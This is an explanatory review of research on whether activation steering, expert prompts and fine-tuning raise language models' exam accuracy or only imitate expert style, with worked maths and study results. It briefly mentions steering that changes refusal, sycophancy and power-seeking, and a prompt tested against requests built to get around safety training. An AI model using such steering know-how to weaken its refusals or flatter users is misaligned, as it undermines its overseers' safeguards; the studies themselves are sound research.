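# Can Activation Steering Elicit Real Domain Expertise, or Only Its Surface Style?

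## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and how to tell expertise from style

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Its common form dates from 2023, and researchers have since used it to make models refuse more or less often, flatter less, or write in a given mood or format. Some have also tried to elicit expertise by steering a model toward "physician" or "chemist". It is much less clear whether this helps the model get more questions right or only makes it write the way physicians and chemists write.

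An exam question might describe a patient who has developed a dry cough on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, where the right answer is to switch to a drug from a related class, such as losartan. A researcher can put this question to a model in four ways. The default is to ask it plainly. An expert prompt adds a sentence before the question telling the model to answer as an experienced physician. Steering keeps the wording the same and adds a "physician" vector to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further on medical material before the researcher asks the plain question. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) distinguishes these methods by what they change, which is the input for prompting, the weights for fine-tuning and the activations for steering.

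Steering, prompting and fine-tuning may each make an answer read more like a doctor's, for example by replacing "a known side effect" with "bradykinin accumulation". We can't tell from the wording alone whether the model picks losartan. If it already picked losartan when asked plainly, the intervention could improve only the tone of its answer to this question.

### The recipe for a steering vector

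A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

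Since layers work by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add something too. The usual recipe needs two sets of text: set A shows the thing the researcher wants, and set B lacks it. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The result is an extracted vector. To steer the model on a new question, the researcher changes the activation $h$ at that layer:

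$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here α is the strength, a single number the researcher picks. Steering needs little data. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, averaged over 500 generated texts on each side and found that steering still worked with ten.

The contents of A and B determine what $v$ captures, which matters a lot for claims about expertise. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built their "physician" vector by subtracting 128 general requests from 128 short requests that a physician might type. This contrasts medical topics with other topics, but doesn't distinguish good physicians from bad ones. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had the model answer the same questions with and without a prompt that assigned an occupation, so the subject matter largely cancels and the manner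 of answering remains. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) describes a recipe that subtracts activations on incorrect clinical reasoning from activations on correct clinical reasoning. People could reasonably call any of these an expert vector, but only the clinical-reasoning recipe is designed to capture correctness.

Smaller choices about the text used to build vectors also matter. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced vectors that worked on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions and often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

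### Layer, token position and strength

A common rule of thumb is to steer a middle layer, but this can fail badly if the model has not yet formed the relevant concept at that depth, because the vector then has little to act on. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. At layer 13, the useful effect of steering, net of the disturbance it caused on unrelated prompts, was almost zero or negative. At the layers the paper's diagnostic picked, this net effect was positive for four of five families of concepts.

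The researcher also has to choose which tokens to steer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares steering every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every output token, or all prompt and output tokens. The largest strengths in its experiments on a Llama model were 5 for all prompt tokens, 80 for the last prompt token or for the output tokens, and 3 for all tokens together. An α of 3 may therefore be a small push in one study and close to the maximum in another. The effect of α also depends on the length of $v$, so the more careful studies give the size of the push relative to the activation. For example, Liu (2026) reports in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* that α = 1.5 amounted to about 17% of the size of the residual stream at the relevant layers.

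If α is too small, steering has no effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why the text becomes incoherent if α is too large. As α grows, the probability of most words first rises and then falls, while the probability of a few words keeps rising. Before a model produces its output, a normalisation step rescales the activation to a standard size. Once $\alpha v$ is much larger than the rest of the activation, the rescaled result is almost entirely the direction of $v$, and the prompt no longer affects the output. With their "medical" vector at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "cardiovascular", "neurological" and "diagnostic". A model near that limit can produce plenty of medical vocabulary but can't answer the lisinopril question.

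Even weak steering makes predictions worse on average. In their simplified model of a transformer, the average error in predicting the next token grows as $\alpha^2$ near α = 0, with no linear term that could make it fall first. Eleven real language models showed the same U-shape on general web text. These results are averages over general text, so they don't rule out a gain on a narrow set of exam questions.

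In practice, researchers search for a layer and a strength that work. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical search, which tries strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, refines in steps of 0.1, and keeps the setting that shows the desired trait most strongly while a coherence score stays at 75 or above. Because this search selects for how strongly the trait shows, the setting it finds for a physician vector may not be the one at which the model gets the most diagnoses right.

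(In a variant, coordinate-setting, the researcher replaces the activation's value along $v$ with a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount.)

### Trained vectors

A trained vector is added to the model in the same way, but the researcher finds it by optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the vector's entries, with all the model's weights frozen, until the model does better on training examples, for instance by assigning more probability to the right answers. This makes trained vectors a useful check on extracted ones. If an extracted vector fails where a trained vector succeeds, the extraction was at fault. If both fail, adding one vector at that place is probably not enough. *ChainSearch* (2026) compares three kinds of vector for this reason: mean differences, the direction a classifier uses to tell two classes of activation apart, and directly optimised vectors.

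Trained vectors are hard to interpret, however. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that they had very little in common with the obvious extracted vectors for the same concepts, and that retraining from a different random start gave noticeably different vectors. So a trained vector that raises medical scores isn't necessarily "the physician direction". Training may also have fitted it to what correct answers on that exam look like, including their format.

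### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the easiest of the three methods to use because it needs no training data and no access to the model's internals. *HyperSteer* (2025) lists the need for such access as a limitation of steering that prompting does not share. This need is the main reason most steering experiments use open models, often with fewer than ten billion parameters. A prompt also changes activations, but the change varies with the question and the token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

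Fine-tuning needs write access to the weights, or a developer who offers training as a service. It also needs examples of good answers or some way of scoring the model's attempts. LoRA, the usual lightweight version, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. How it compares with steering depends heavily on the amount of data. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from labelled prompts (200 in most cases), then used ten worked examples to learn how strongly to apply them at each token. Their method matched or beat LoRA trained on the same ten examples. Ten examples is very few for fine-tuning, so this low-data result doesn't show what a serious medical training run would achieve.

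*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours. Its categories are persona archetypes, personality traits, misaligned behaviour, style and format, and imitations of public figures. None of them covers whether answers are correct, which is fairly typical of the steering literature, so evidence about correctness has to come from exams.

### The exams

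Six exams come up repeatedly in work on steering and expertise.

- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, medicine and law among them.
- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists even with a search engine.
- MedQA takes multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams; its usual English test set has 1,273.
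- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and the model writes out its own answer.
- MATH does the same with problems from school mathematics competitions.
- WMDP asks multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons or mounting attacks.

Steering can change a model's manner with little effect on its exam score. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) optimised vectors for traits such as power-seeking and tested them on a sample of MMLU questions. Llama-2-7b-chat scored between 45.4% and 46.0% with these vectors and 45.9% without them.

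### What a better score could mean

If the score does rise, the model may have gained new knowledge, meaning facts or methods that its weights did not support before. Training on medical material can add such knowledge, but an extracted vector is unlikely to, because it is an average of activations that the same model already produces.

The model may instead be showing a latent ability that its weights already supported but its default output did not show. Liu's results give a rough sense of how much latent ability there can be. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 65% of MedQA correctly in a single attempt, and 72.7% when Liu sampled ten attempts per question and took the majority answer. That gain needed no new medical knowledge. Liu also reports that at least one of the ten attempts was right for 94.2% of questions, but this isn't evidence of an enormous reserve of hidden ability.

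 On four-option questions, ten blind guesses would include the right answer about 94% of the time.

Or the score may have risen for reasons that have little to do with medicine. The model may now state its choice in a form that the grading program can read, or lean toward an option letter that happens to be right more often. *Med-R$^3$* (2025) reports a striking rise after medical training: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 31.2% to 67.2% on the US part of MedQA under the plainest way of asking. But Liu measured the same model, with no medical training, at 65% to 69%. The two setups differ in ways that make an exact comparison impossible, but a large part of that 36-point rise may reflect the prompt or the answer format. (With retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning the trained model reached 75.9%, which is above anything in Liu's single-attempt results.)

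The boundary between format and latent ability is not always sharp. A vector that makes a model write out its reasoning before answering changes the format, but it may well also help the model solve more problems. That effect is more than style, though it isn't medical expertise either.

### Five tests of a claim to expertise

A claim that steering brings out expertise should pass five tests.

To show expertise, steering has to raise accuracy on questions that were not used to choose its settings. Potertì and colleagues tried the first 80% of a model's layers, several token positions and two strengths, and for each strength kept the combination that scored best on the same questions they then reported. For Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, the physician vector at α = 1 raised a medicine score of 0.62 by about two percentage points (3.2% in relative terms), or five questions out of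 241. There was no gain at α = 3. Picking the best of dozens of settings on 241 questions should produce a few extra right answers by luck. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing layers and strength on validation questions only, scoring the result on separate test questions, and repeating over several random splits.

The gain also has to exceed what a random vector of the same size produces. Otherwise, it may come from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), a vision-language model averaged 66.6% unsteered, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with the real ones. A study needs to test several random vectors, because a single one can shift the results by itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured behaviour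 by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the steering strengths. Hsu and colleagues found that random directions even steered usefully on several tasks once the strength could vary with context. *SteerCheck* (2026) considers a closer control, a vector built in the same way as the real one but with randomised signs, and measures how much of the target direction remains in it.

If the vector carries medical expertise, it should help more in medicine than elsewhere. An equal gain in medicine, law and mathematics suggests something general, such as better compliance with the answer format. In one of the odd cases reported by Potertì and colleagues, an "ecologist" vector at α = 1 improved Qwen-7B-Chat's score by 13% in electrical engineering and computer science but by only 2.3% in natural science, the vector's own field (both relative to the unsteered score).

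To count as evidence of expertise, a gain from steering must not be explained by a format fix or a preference for certain answer letters. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used vectors to raise compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% without giving the model the instruction in words. Vectors can also favor particular answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from questions where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. If a vector carried the meaning "expected", it should have pushed the model toward whichever letter now had that meaning, but the push mostly stayed with the old letter. On the study's log-likelihood scale, the push toward the original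 letters was 4.63 before the reassignment and between 3.00 and 4.13 after it, while the push toward the original meanings fell to between −0.97 and 2.18.

This doesn't always happen. On a different dataset of social judgments the vectors followed meaning, so researchers have to check for it in each study by shuffling the letters. Extracting the vector before the answer options appear in the text also helps, and removed about 98% of the letter effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Potertì and colleagues left out the last fifth of the layers because a vector added close to the output can directly favour "A" or "C". Total accuracy can hide these effects. When Liu steered on MedQA, between 38% and 56% of answers changed and drifted toward one dominant option, yet the targeted vectors left accuracy roughly unchanged.

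Finally, the gain has to hold when the model writes freely and someone grades the answer for correctness. Many studies use forced-choice scoring, which reads the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters instead of having it write one. The two methods can give different results. Gao and colleagues re-tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vectors had a large effect on multiple-choice scores but no detectable effect on written answers, while the sycophancy vectors changed the written answers instead.

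Telling expertise from style also depends on how answers are graded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge model that counted a concept as present if any related word appeared, "even if it does not make sense". That is a sensible way to measure whether a concept shows up, but text steered with their "medical" vector could pass with just a string of words like "cardiovascular" and "clinical". To test expertise in the case of the patient with the cough, a grader needs to check whether the answer recommends switching to a drug like losartan.

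## What one added vector can change in theory

A physician vector is the same whether the question is about a cough or a broken wrist, so it can't contain information about which treatment a particular patient needs. This is the simplest argument that steering cannot supply expertise. The argument is strong when the vector is added at the last layer but weaker when it is added earlier, because later layers then combine the vector with the question.

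### A constant shift at the last layer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. If a researcher steers at this point, the scores become

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The first term depends on the question and the second doesn't. If the model answers with a single letter, steering adds the same four numbers to the scores of A, B, C and D on every question. (The formula leaves out the final normalisation step. In Llama-type models this divides all the scores for a question by the same number, which doesn't change which one is highest.)

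Suppose a vector adds 1 to the score of A and nothing to the scores of the other letters, and the correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second.

| | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1, default | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | C (wrong) |
| Question 1, steered | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | A (right) |
| Question 2, default | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | B (right) |
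| Question 2, steered | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A (wrong) |

The model gets one question right with or without the added vector. If each letter is correct equally often and the model has no initial bias toward any letter, a small shift toward A leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. A large shift lowers accuracy toward 25%, because the model ends up answering A every time.

However, a constant shift can help a lot if the model starts out biased. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. But in random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its preference for YES was stronger for the valid one 89% of the time. Subtracting a constant from that preference, fitted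 on other questions, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave about the same accuracy, mostly by removing the same bias.

Villuri and colleagues adjusted output scores rather than activations, but a vector added at the last layer could make the same correction. So a 31-point gain on an exam can come from one number that contains no information about the subject. They also found a case that no constant could fix, in which a larger Qwen model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO. Under one ordering of the options, its scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and accuracy stayed around 50% after the correction.

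The constant-shift argument also depends on the answer being a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning, a shift can change the first word, which then affects the rest of the text. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct solutions to maths problems. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". The ability to do the maths was already in the weights. Appending "To" to each prompt, without the vector, raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

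### Thresholds at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the shifted activation still has to pass through the remaining layers, and these are nonlinear. Many of their units produce little or no output until their input passes a threshold. Imagine a unit whose input $x$ measures how strongly a question suggests a cough caused by a blood-pressure drug, and whose output is

$$\max(0,\; x - 1)$$

Say the lisinopril question gives $x = 0.8$ and a question about a broken wrist gives $x = 0.1$. The unit outputs 0 on both. A steering vector that adds 0.5 to $x$ on every question raises these inputs to 1.3 and 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.3 on the lisinopril question and still outputs 0 on the wrist question. If later weights connect this unit to "losartan", this constant shift makes losartan more likely only on the question where it is the right answer.

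In this example, the weights already connected the cough to losartan, so steering released a latent ability without adding medical knowledge. The vector also needed a suitable strength. If it added 2 instead of 0.5, the unit would fire on both questions, and the model would recommend losartan for the wrist too. Experiments on models trained to withhold an ability have found a similar threshold in practice.

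Real layers contain thousands of units that all read from the same residual stream, so a vector that pushes one useful unit over its threshold also shifts the inputs of many others. Increasing the strength α doesn't solve this. The added vector can grow without limit, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the combined response of the later layers stays below a fixed limit, because each layer normalises its input first.

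There is decent evidence that fixed vectors can trigger computation that depends on the input. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracted vectors from prompts that demonstrated a task through examples. A vector for "give the opposite of this word" can make the model apply the task to whatever word comes next, even though the vector contains no list of opposites. These vectors had strong effects in the middle layers. They often contained information about what kind of output the task calls for, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector, so they seem to do more than favour a set of plausible answers.

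Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector one layer before the last and got a larger gain than at the last layer. When they added this vector after the final layer's computation, where nothing nonlinear could act on it, the extra gain mostly disappeared. In the Qwen model, the extra gain came mainly from the vector passing through the part of the layer that contains threshold-like units. But the vector promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and the markers that open a Python comment. These help with procedure, and it is hard to find any new mathematical fact in them.

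### How much information a vector can hold

Another argument against steering is that the added vectors are too small to hold a medical library. One vector at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, while the model has about 8 billion weights, roughly 61,000 times as many. At 16 bits per number, the vectors can add at most 2.1 million bits (256 kilobytes) of new information.

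A trained vector could still add knowledge, because passing an exam takes far less information than a library contains. The answer key to MedQA's 1,273 four-option test questions takes up only 2,546 bits, and a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits.

A trained vector can use some of that room to carry information that the weights lack. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of the input to Llama-3.1-8B and, with the weights frozen, optimised it until the model reproduced a chosen text. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of tokens correct. It worked equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent to be in the model's training data. The vector supplied about 4,800 bits that the model could not have predicted, nearly twice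 the information in the MedQA answer key.

Recitation alone doesn't show whether the model can use this information for anything else. The setup also differs from ordinary steering because the trained vector sits at one position in the input, where later tokens can attend to it, instead of being added to every activation. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that recall of the stored text is fragile. With 1,568 tokens in the vector, the model predicted 99.96% of them correctly when it was shown the true preceding text at each step, but only about 40% on average when it had to continue from its own output. A more careful procedure stored an average of 1,438 tokens with perfect recall.

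Tarasov and colleagues then gave models multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and school science, with both the stored vector and the original text placed before each question. The vector lowered accuracy moderately but consistently. When the models had to write their answers, they failed almost completely. A vector can therefore store a text exactly and still make the model worse at other tasks, so this kind of storage is a poor model of expertise.

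A more general result also gives reason to be wary of arguments from size. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random, fixed weights, training only a constant added to each unit's input. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. In the proof, a huge random network contains, by chance, a small network that computes nearly the right function, and the constants switch off the other units by keeping their inputs below threshold.

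In one experiment, a network with 32,000 units learned seven image-classification tasks. Its random weights stayed the same throughout, and each task had its own set of constants. On most tasks, it roughly matched a fully trained network with about 25 million parameters. Since the weights were random, it would be odd to say that the constants merely brought out knowledge already in the network.

This result doesn't apply directly to steering. The proof requires extremely wide networks and gives each unit its own constant. A steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 numbers to shift the inputs of 14,336 units in a layer, so it can't shift each one independently. But the result does mean that we can't tell whether a trained vector adds knowledge by counting its parameters. We have to test it on questions it was not trained on.

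### How much hidden knowledge there is to release

If steering mostly releases what the weights already support, its potential depends on how much of that is missing from the model's default output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this for simple facts. It tested three open models, from Meta (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Google (9 billion), on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors.

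For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them as right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it never came up. They then scored every answer in two ways. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it calls a proposed answer true. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

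The probe beat the best external score for every model and topic, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of all questions in the study, the model never produced the correct answer but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

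These figures are weak evidence of what steering could do. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it. Recognising "Volvo Buses" when it is offered is easier than producing it, and the study does not show that one fixed vector could close this gap. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions, while the external scores had no training, which may explain some of the probe's lead.

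Villuri and colleagues raise the main challenge by arguing that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the model's output scores. For the smallest model on their logic task, a probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, while the model's own scores did so 89% of the time. At 8 billion parameters, the probe led by less than one percentage point. When models wrote out conclusions, ten surface features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

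This is a serious problem for studies that compare a probe with the model's final answers. It is less serious for the 2025 study of facts, which compared the probe with output scores and ranked answers within each question, so a constant bias toward YES would not change the ranking. The answers in that study were also short names, which have fewer surface features for a probe to pick up. The two results probably differ partly because checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a different task from recalling a fact such as who married whom.

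*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a method that needs no access to activations, so it could test much larger models. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse (asking for the band given the club instead of the club given the band). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98%. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Requiring four correct answers makes recall look worse than an ordinary exam would, but the models still have a lot of stored knowledge that steering might release.

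Letting these models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. It recovered far fewer of the facts that were not stored, so most of the effect seems to be better recall rather than deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning lets models reach answers to single-fact questions that are otherwise practically unreachable, though made-up facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason recall more facts when told to think step by step, and that further training with rewards improves recall again.

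A fixed vector that makes a model reason before it answers could raise exam scores even on plain recall questions. The vector would need no medical content, because the reasoning would supply whatever is specific to the question. But an instruction to think step by step might have the same effect.

### When a single direction steers reliably

An extracted vector is an average of differences between activations, and it represents those differences well only if they point in similar directions. Suppose two training pairs give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3 because the second components cancel. The average doesn't point in the exact direction of either difference, and it would shrink toward zero if the two pointed further apart.

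Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering's success depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Its effects also varied from input to input, partly because of spurious biases, and some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Braun and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the activations. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its attitudes and personality. For each set, they extracted a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured agreement within a set as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the vector, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if the differences are at right angles to the vector. Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer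 questions on which steering backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

Separation between the two classes was also predictive. To measure it, they projected each activation onto the line between the two class averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected values with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If $d'$ is large, the two groups barely overlap, and one shift can move most activations from one group to the other. If they overlap heavily, any single shift will be wrong for many questions.

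*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) helps to separate a wrong direction from a wrong strength. In the most steerable sets, the difference for a typical pair was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, as would be expected if differences pointing in different directions partly cancelled out. The relative spread of the lengths was similar across all the sets. The main problem was therefore that the pairs called for different directions, which tuning α can't fix. Braun concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for some behaviours.

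The thesis also reports that trained classifiers could separate the two classes even in the sets that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the information is there and the averaging recipe misses it, because the classifiers had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups it was trained on.

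These results suggest that expert style should be easier to steer than correctness. Differences between medical and general requests all share medical subject matter, so they are likely to agree. Differences between correct and incorrect medical answers may have much less in common, since one pair might be about a drug's side effects and the next about how to read an X-ray. This extrapolates from personality questions and a single 2023 model, but a researcher can easily check it by computing the agreement before steering anything. High agreement wouldn't guarantee success, because the direction may be entangled with others that the model needs, as Liu found in medical question answering.

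## Expert prompts tested on exam questions

Telling a model to answer as an experienced physician takes one sentence, so a physician steering vector is only worth building if it works better than that prompt. Beating the prompt on exams shows little, because expert prompts rarely make recent models more accurate and sometimes make small models much less accurate. A fair test has to compare steering with a stronger prompt, such as one that makes the model reason first or shows it worked examples.

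### Broad labels and long profiles

The best-known test of expert prompts is *Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report by Savir Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School. They gave six models questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The prompts told the model to act as an expert in the question's field, an expert in another field, or someone who knows very little, such as a toddler. Expert roles that matched the question's field did not significantly change accuracy, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The low-knowledge roles generally reduced accuracy.

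Mullens and Shen replied in March 2026 that this null result was built into the study's design. The worry is reasonable in general, because "You are a physics expert" adds nothing that a physics question doesn't already make obvious. A test of such labels could therefore find no effect even if richer expert prompts worked. The best check is to look at results from other researchers who use richer prompts.

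Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested expert prompts on exam questions using a current model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompts came from a public collection of 503 profession profiles with a median length of about 2,500 words. Each profile describes how a specialist frames problems, which tools to use, what usually goes wrong and when the work is finished. Kassis compared the matched profile with four alternatives: "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening sentence alone ("You are an experienced bioinformatician"), a general guide to scientific rigour, and a full profile from an unrelated field.

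Across 4,488 questions from nine science tests, the matched profile averaged 0.6 percentage points below the plain baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.5 below to 0.2 above. It also scored 0.5 points below its own opening sentence used alone as an expert prompt, 0.9 below the general guide and 0.3 below the profile from the wrong field. The one-sentence prompt therefore scored within about 0.2 points of the baseline. On MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam, the profile lowered the score by 2.2 points, though whether that drop is statistically significant depends on how the analysis groups the questions.

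Kassis works for the company that made the profiles, so any bias would probably have favoured the profiles. With them, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much, including its reasoning, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, but the model didn't answer more questions correctly.

In one part of the study, an apparent gain from "expertise" arose by accident. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, 27.9% of calls with the short baseline prompt failed for technical reasons at the first attempt, compared with 1.2% of calls with the profile. If failed calls count as wrong answers, the baseline scored 54.0% and the profile 71.6%. But a profile from the wrong field scored 71.9%, so the gain of nearly 18 points did not come from the profession described.

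In a separate test, the model had to solve 60 bioinformatics problems by analysing data files with software tools. It solved 46.7% with a bioinformatician profile and 56.7% without one. Much of this gap came from the limits on time and tokens, because the long profile used up tokens on every turn. Among first-run attempts that finished within the limits, 87.9% succeeded with the profile and 87.8% without it.

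Results in medicine are similar. Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, wrote prompts for ten clinical roles, including medical student, resident and attending physician. They tested the prompts on three medical exams with four Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The roles did not significantly improve medical reasoning, and the gains that did appear were unstable.

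Liang and colleagues also looked for reasoning specific to each role. They identified the units whose activity changed most under a given role prompt and set the output of those units to zero. If the attending-physician prompt had activated a distinct way of reasoning, removing its units should have reduced performance more under that prompt than under the medical-student prompt. The reduction was about the same for every role. This is only modest evidence about reasoning, because the units that a prompt changes most may not be the ones the model uses to solve the case.

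### Large losses in small models

Some studies report that expert prompts lower accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They also compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent.

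| Model | Default | Matched expert | Average of 12 roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

Long expert prompts did raise scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a judge model marks out of ten. The five included writing, role-play and extracting information from text, the last of which rose by 0.65 points. Coding fell by 0.65 points. These figures are rough because each category has only ten questions. A "safety monitor" prompt also made a model refuse more of the requests designed to get around its safety training, raising the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

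Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts in their first stage of training and learn to follow instructions in a later one. An expert prompt would strengthen instruction-following, which helps with tone, format and refusals, but interfere with the recall of facts. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Longer prompts did more harm on MMLU, and Llama, which its developers had trained heavily to follow system prompts, lost 22 points while Mistral lost 1.4.

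However, the details of the MMLU results point to a bias toward one answer letter. Hu and colleagues used forced-choice scoring, so the model never wrote an answer. They had no expert prompt for two of MMLU's four subject areas, social sciences and "other", and used a "helpful assistant" prompt for both. With that prompt, Llama scored 68.0% on "other" but only 21.8% on social sciences, down from 77.3% and below the 25% expected from guessing. A strong bias toward one letter would explain that score much better than a loss of knowledge, because a prompt about being helpful seems unlikely to erase what a model knows about social science in particular.

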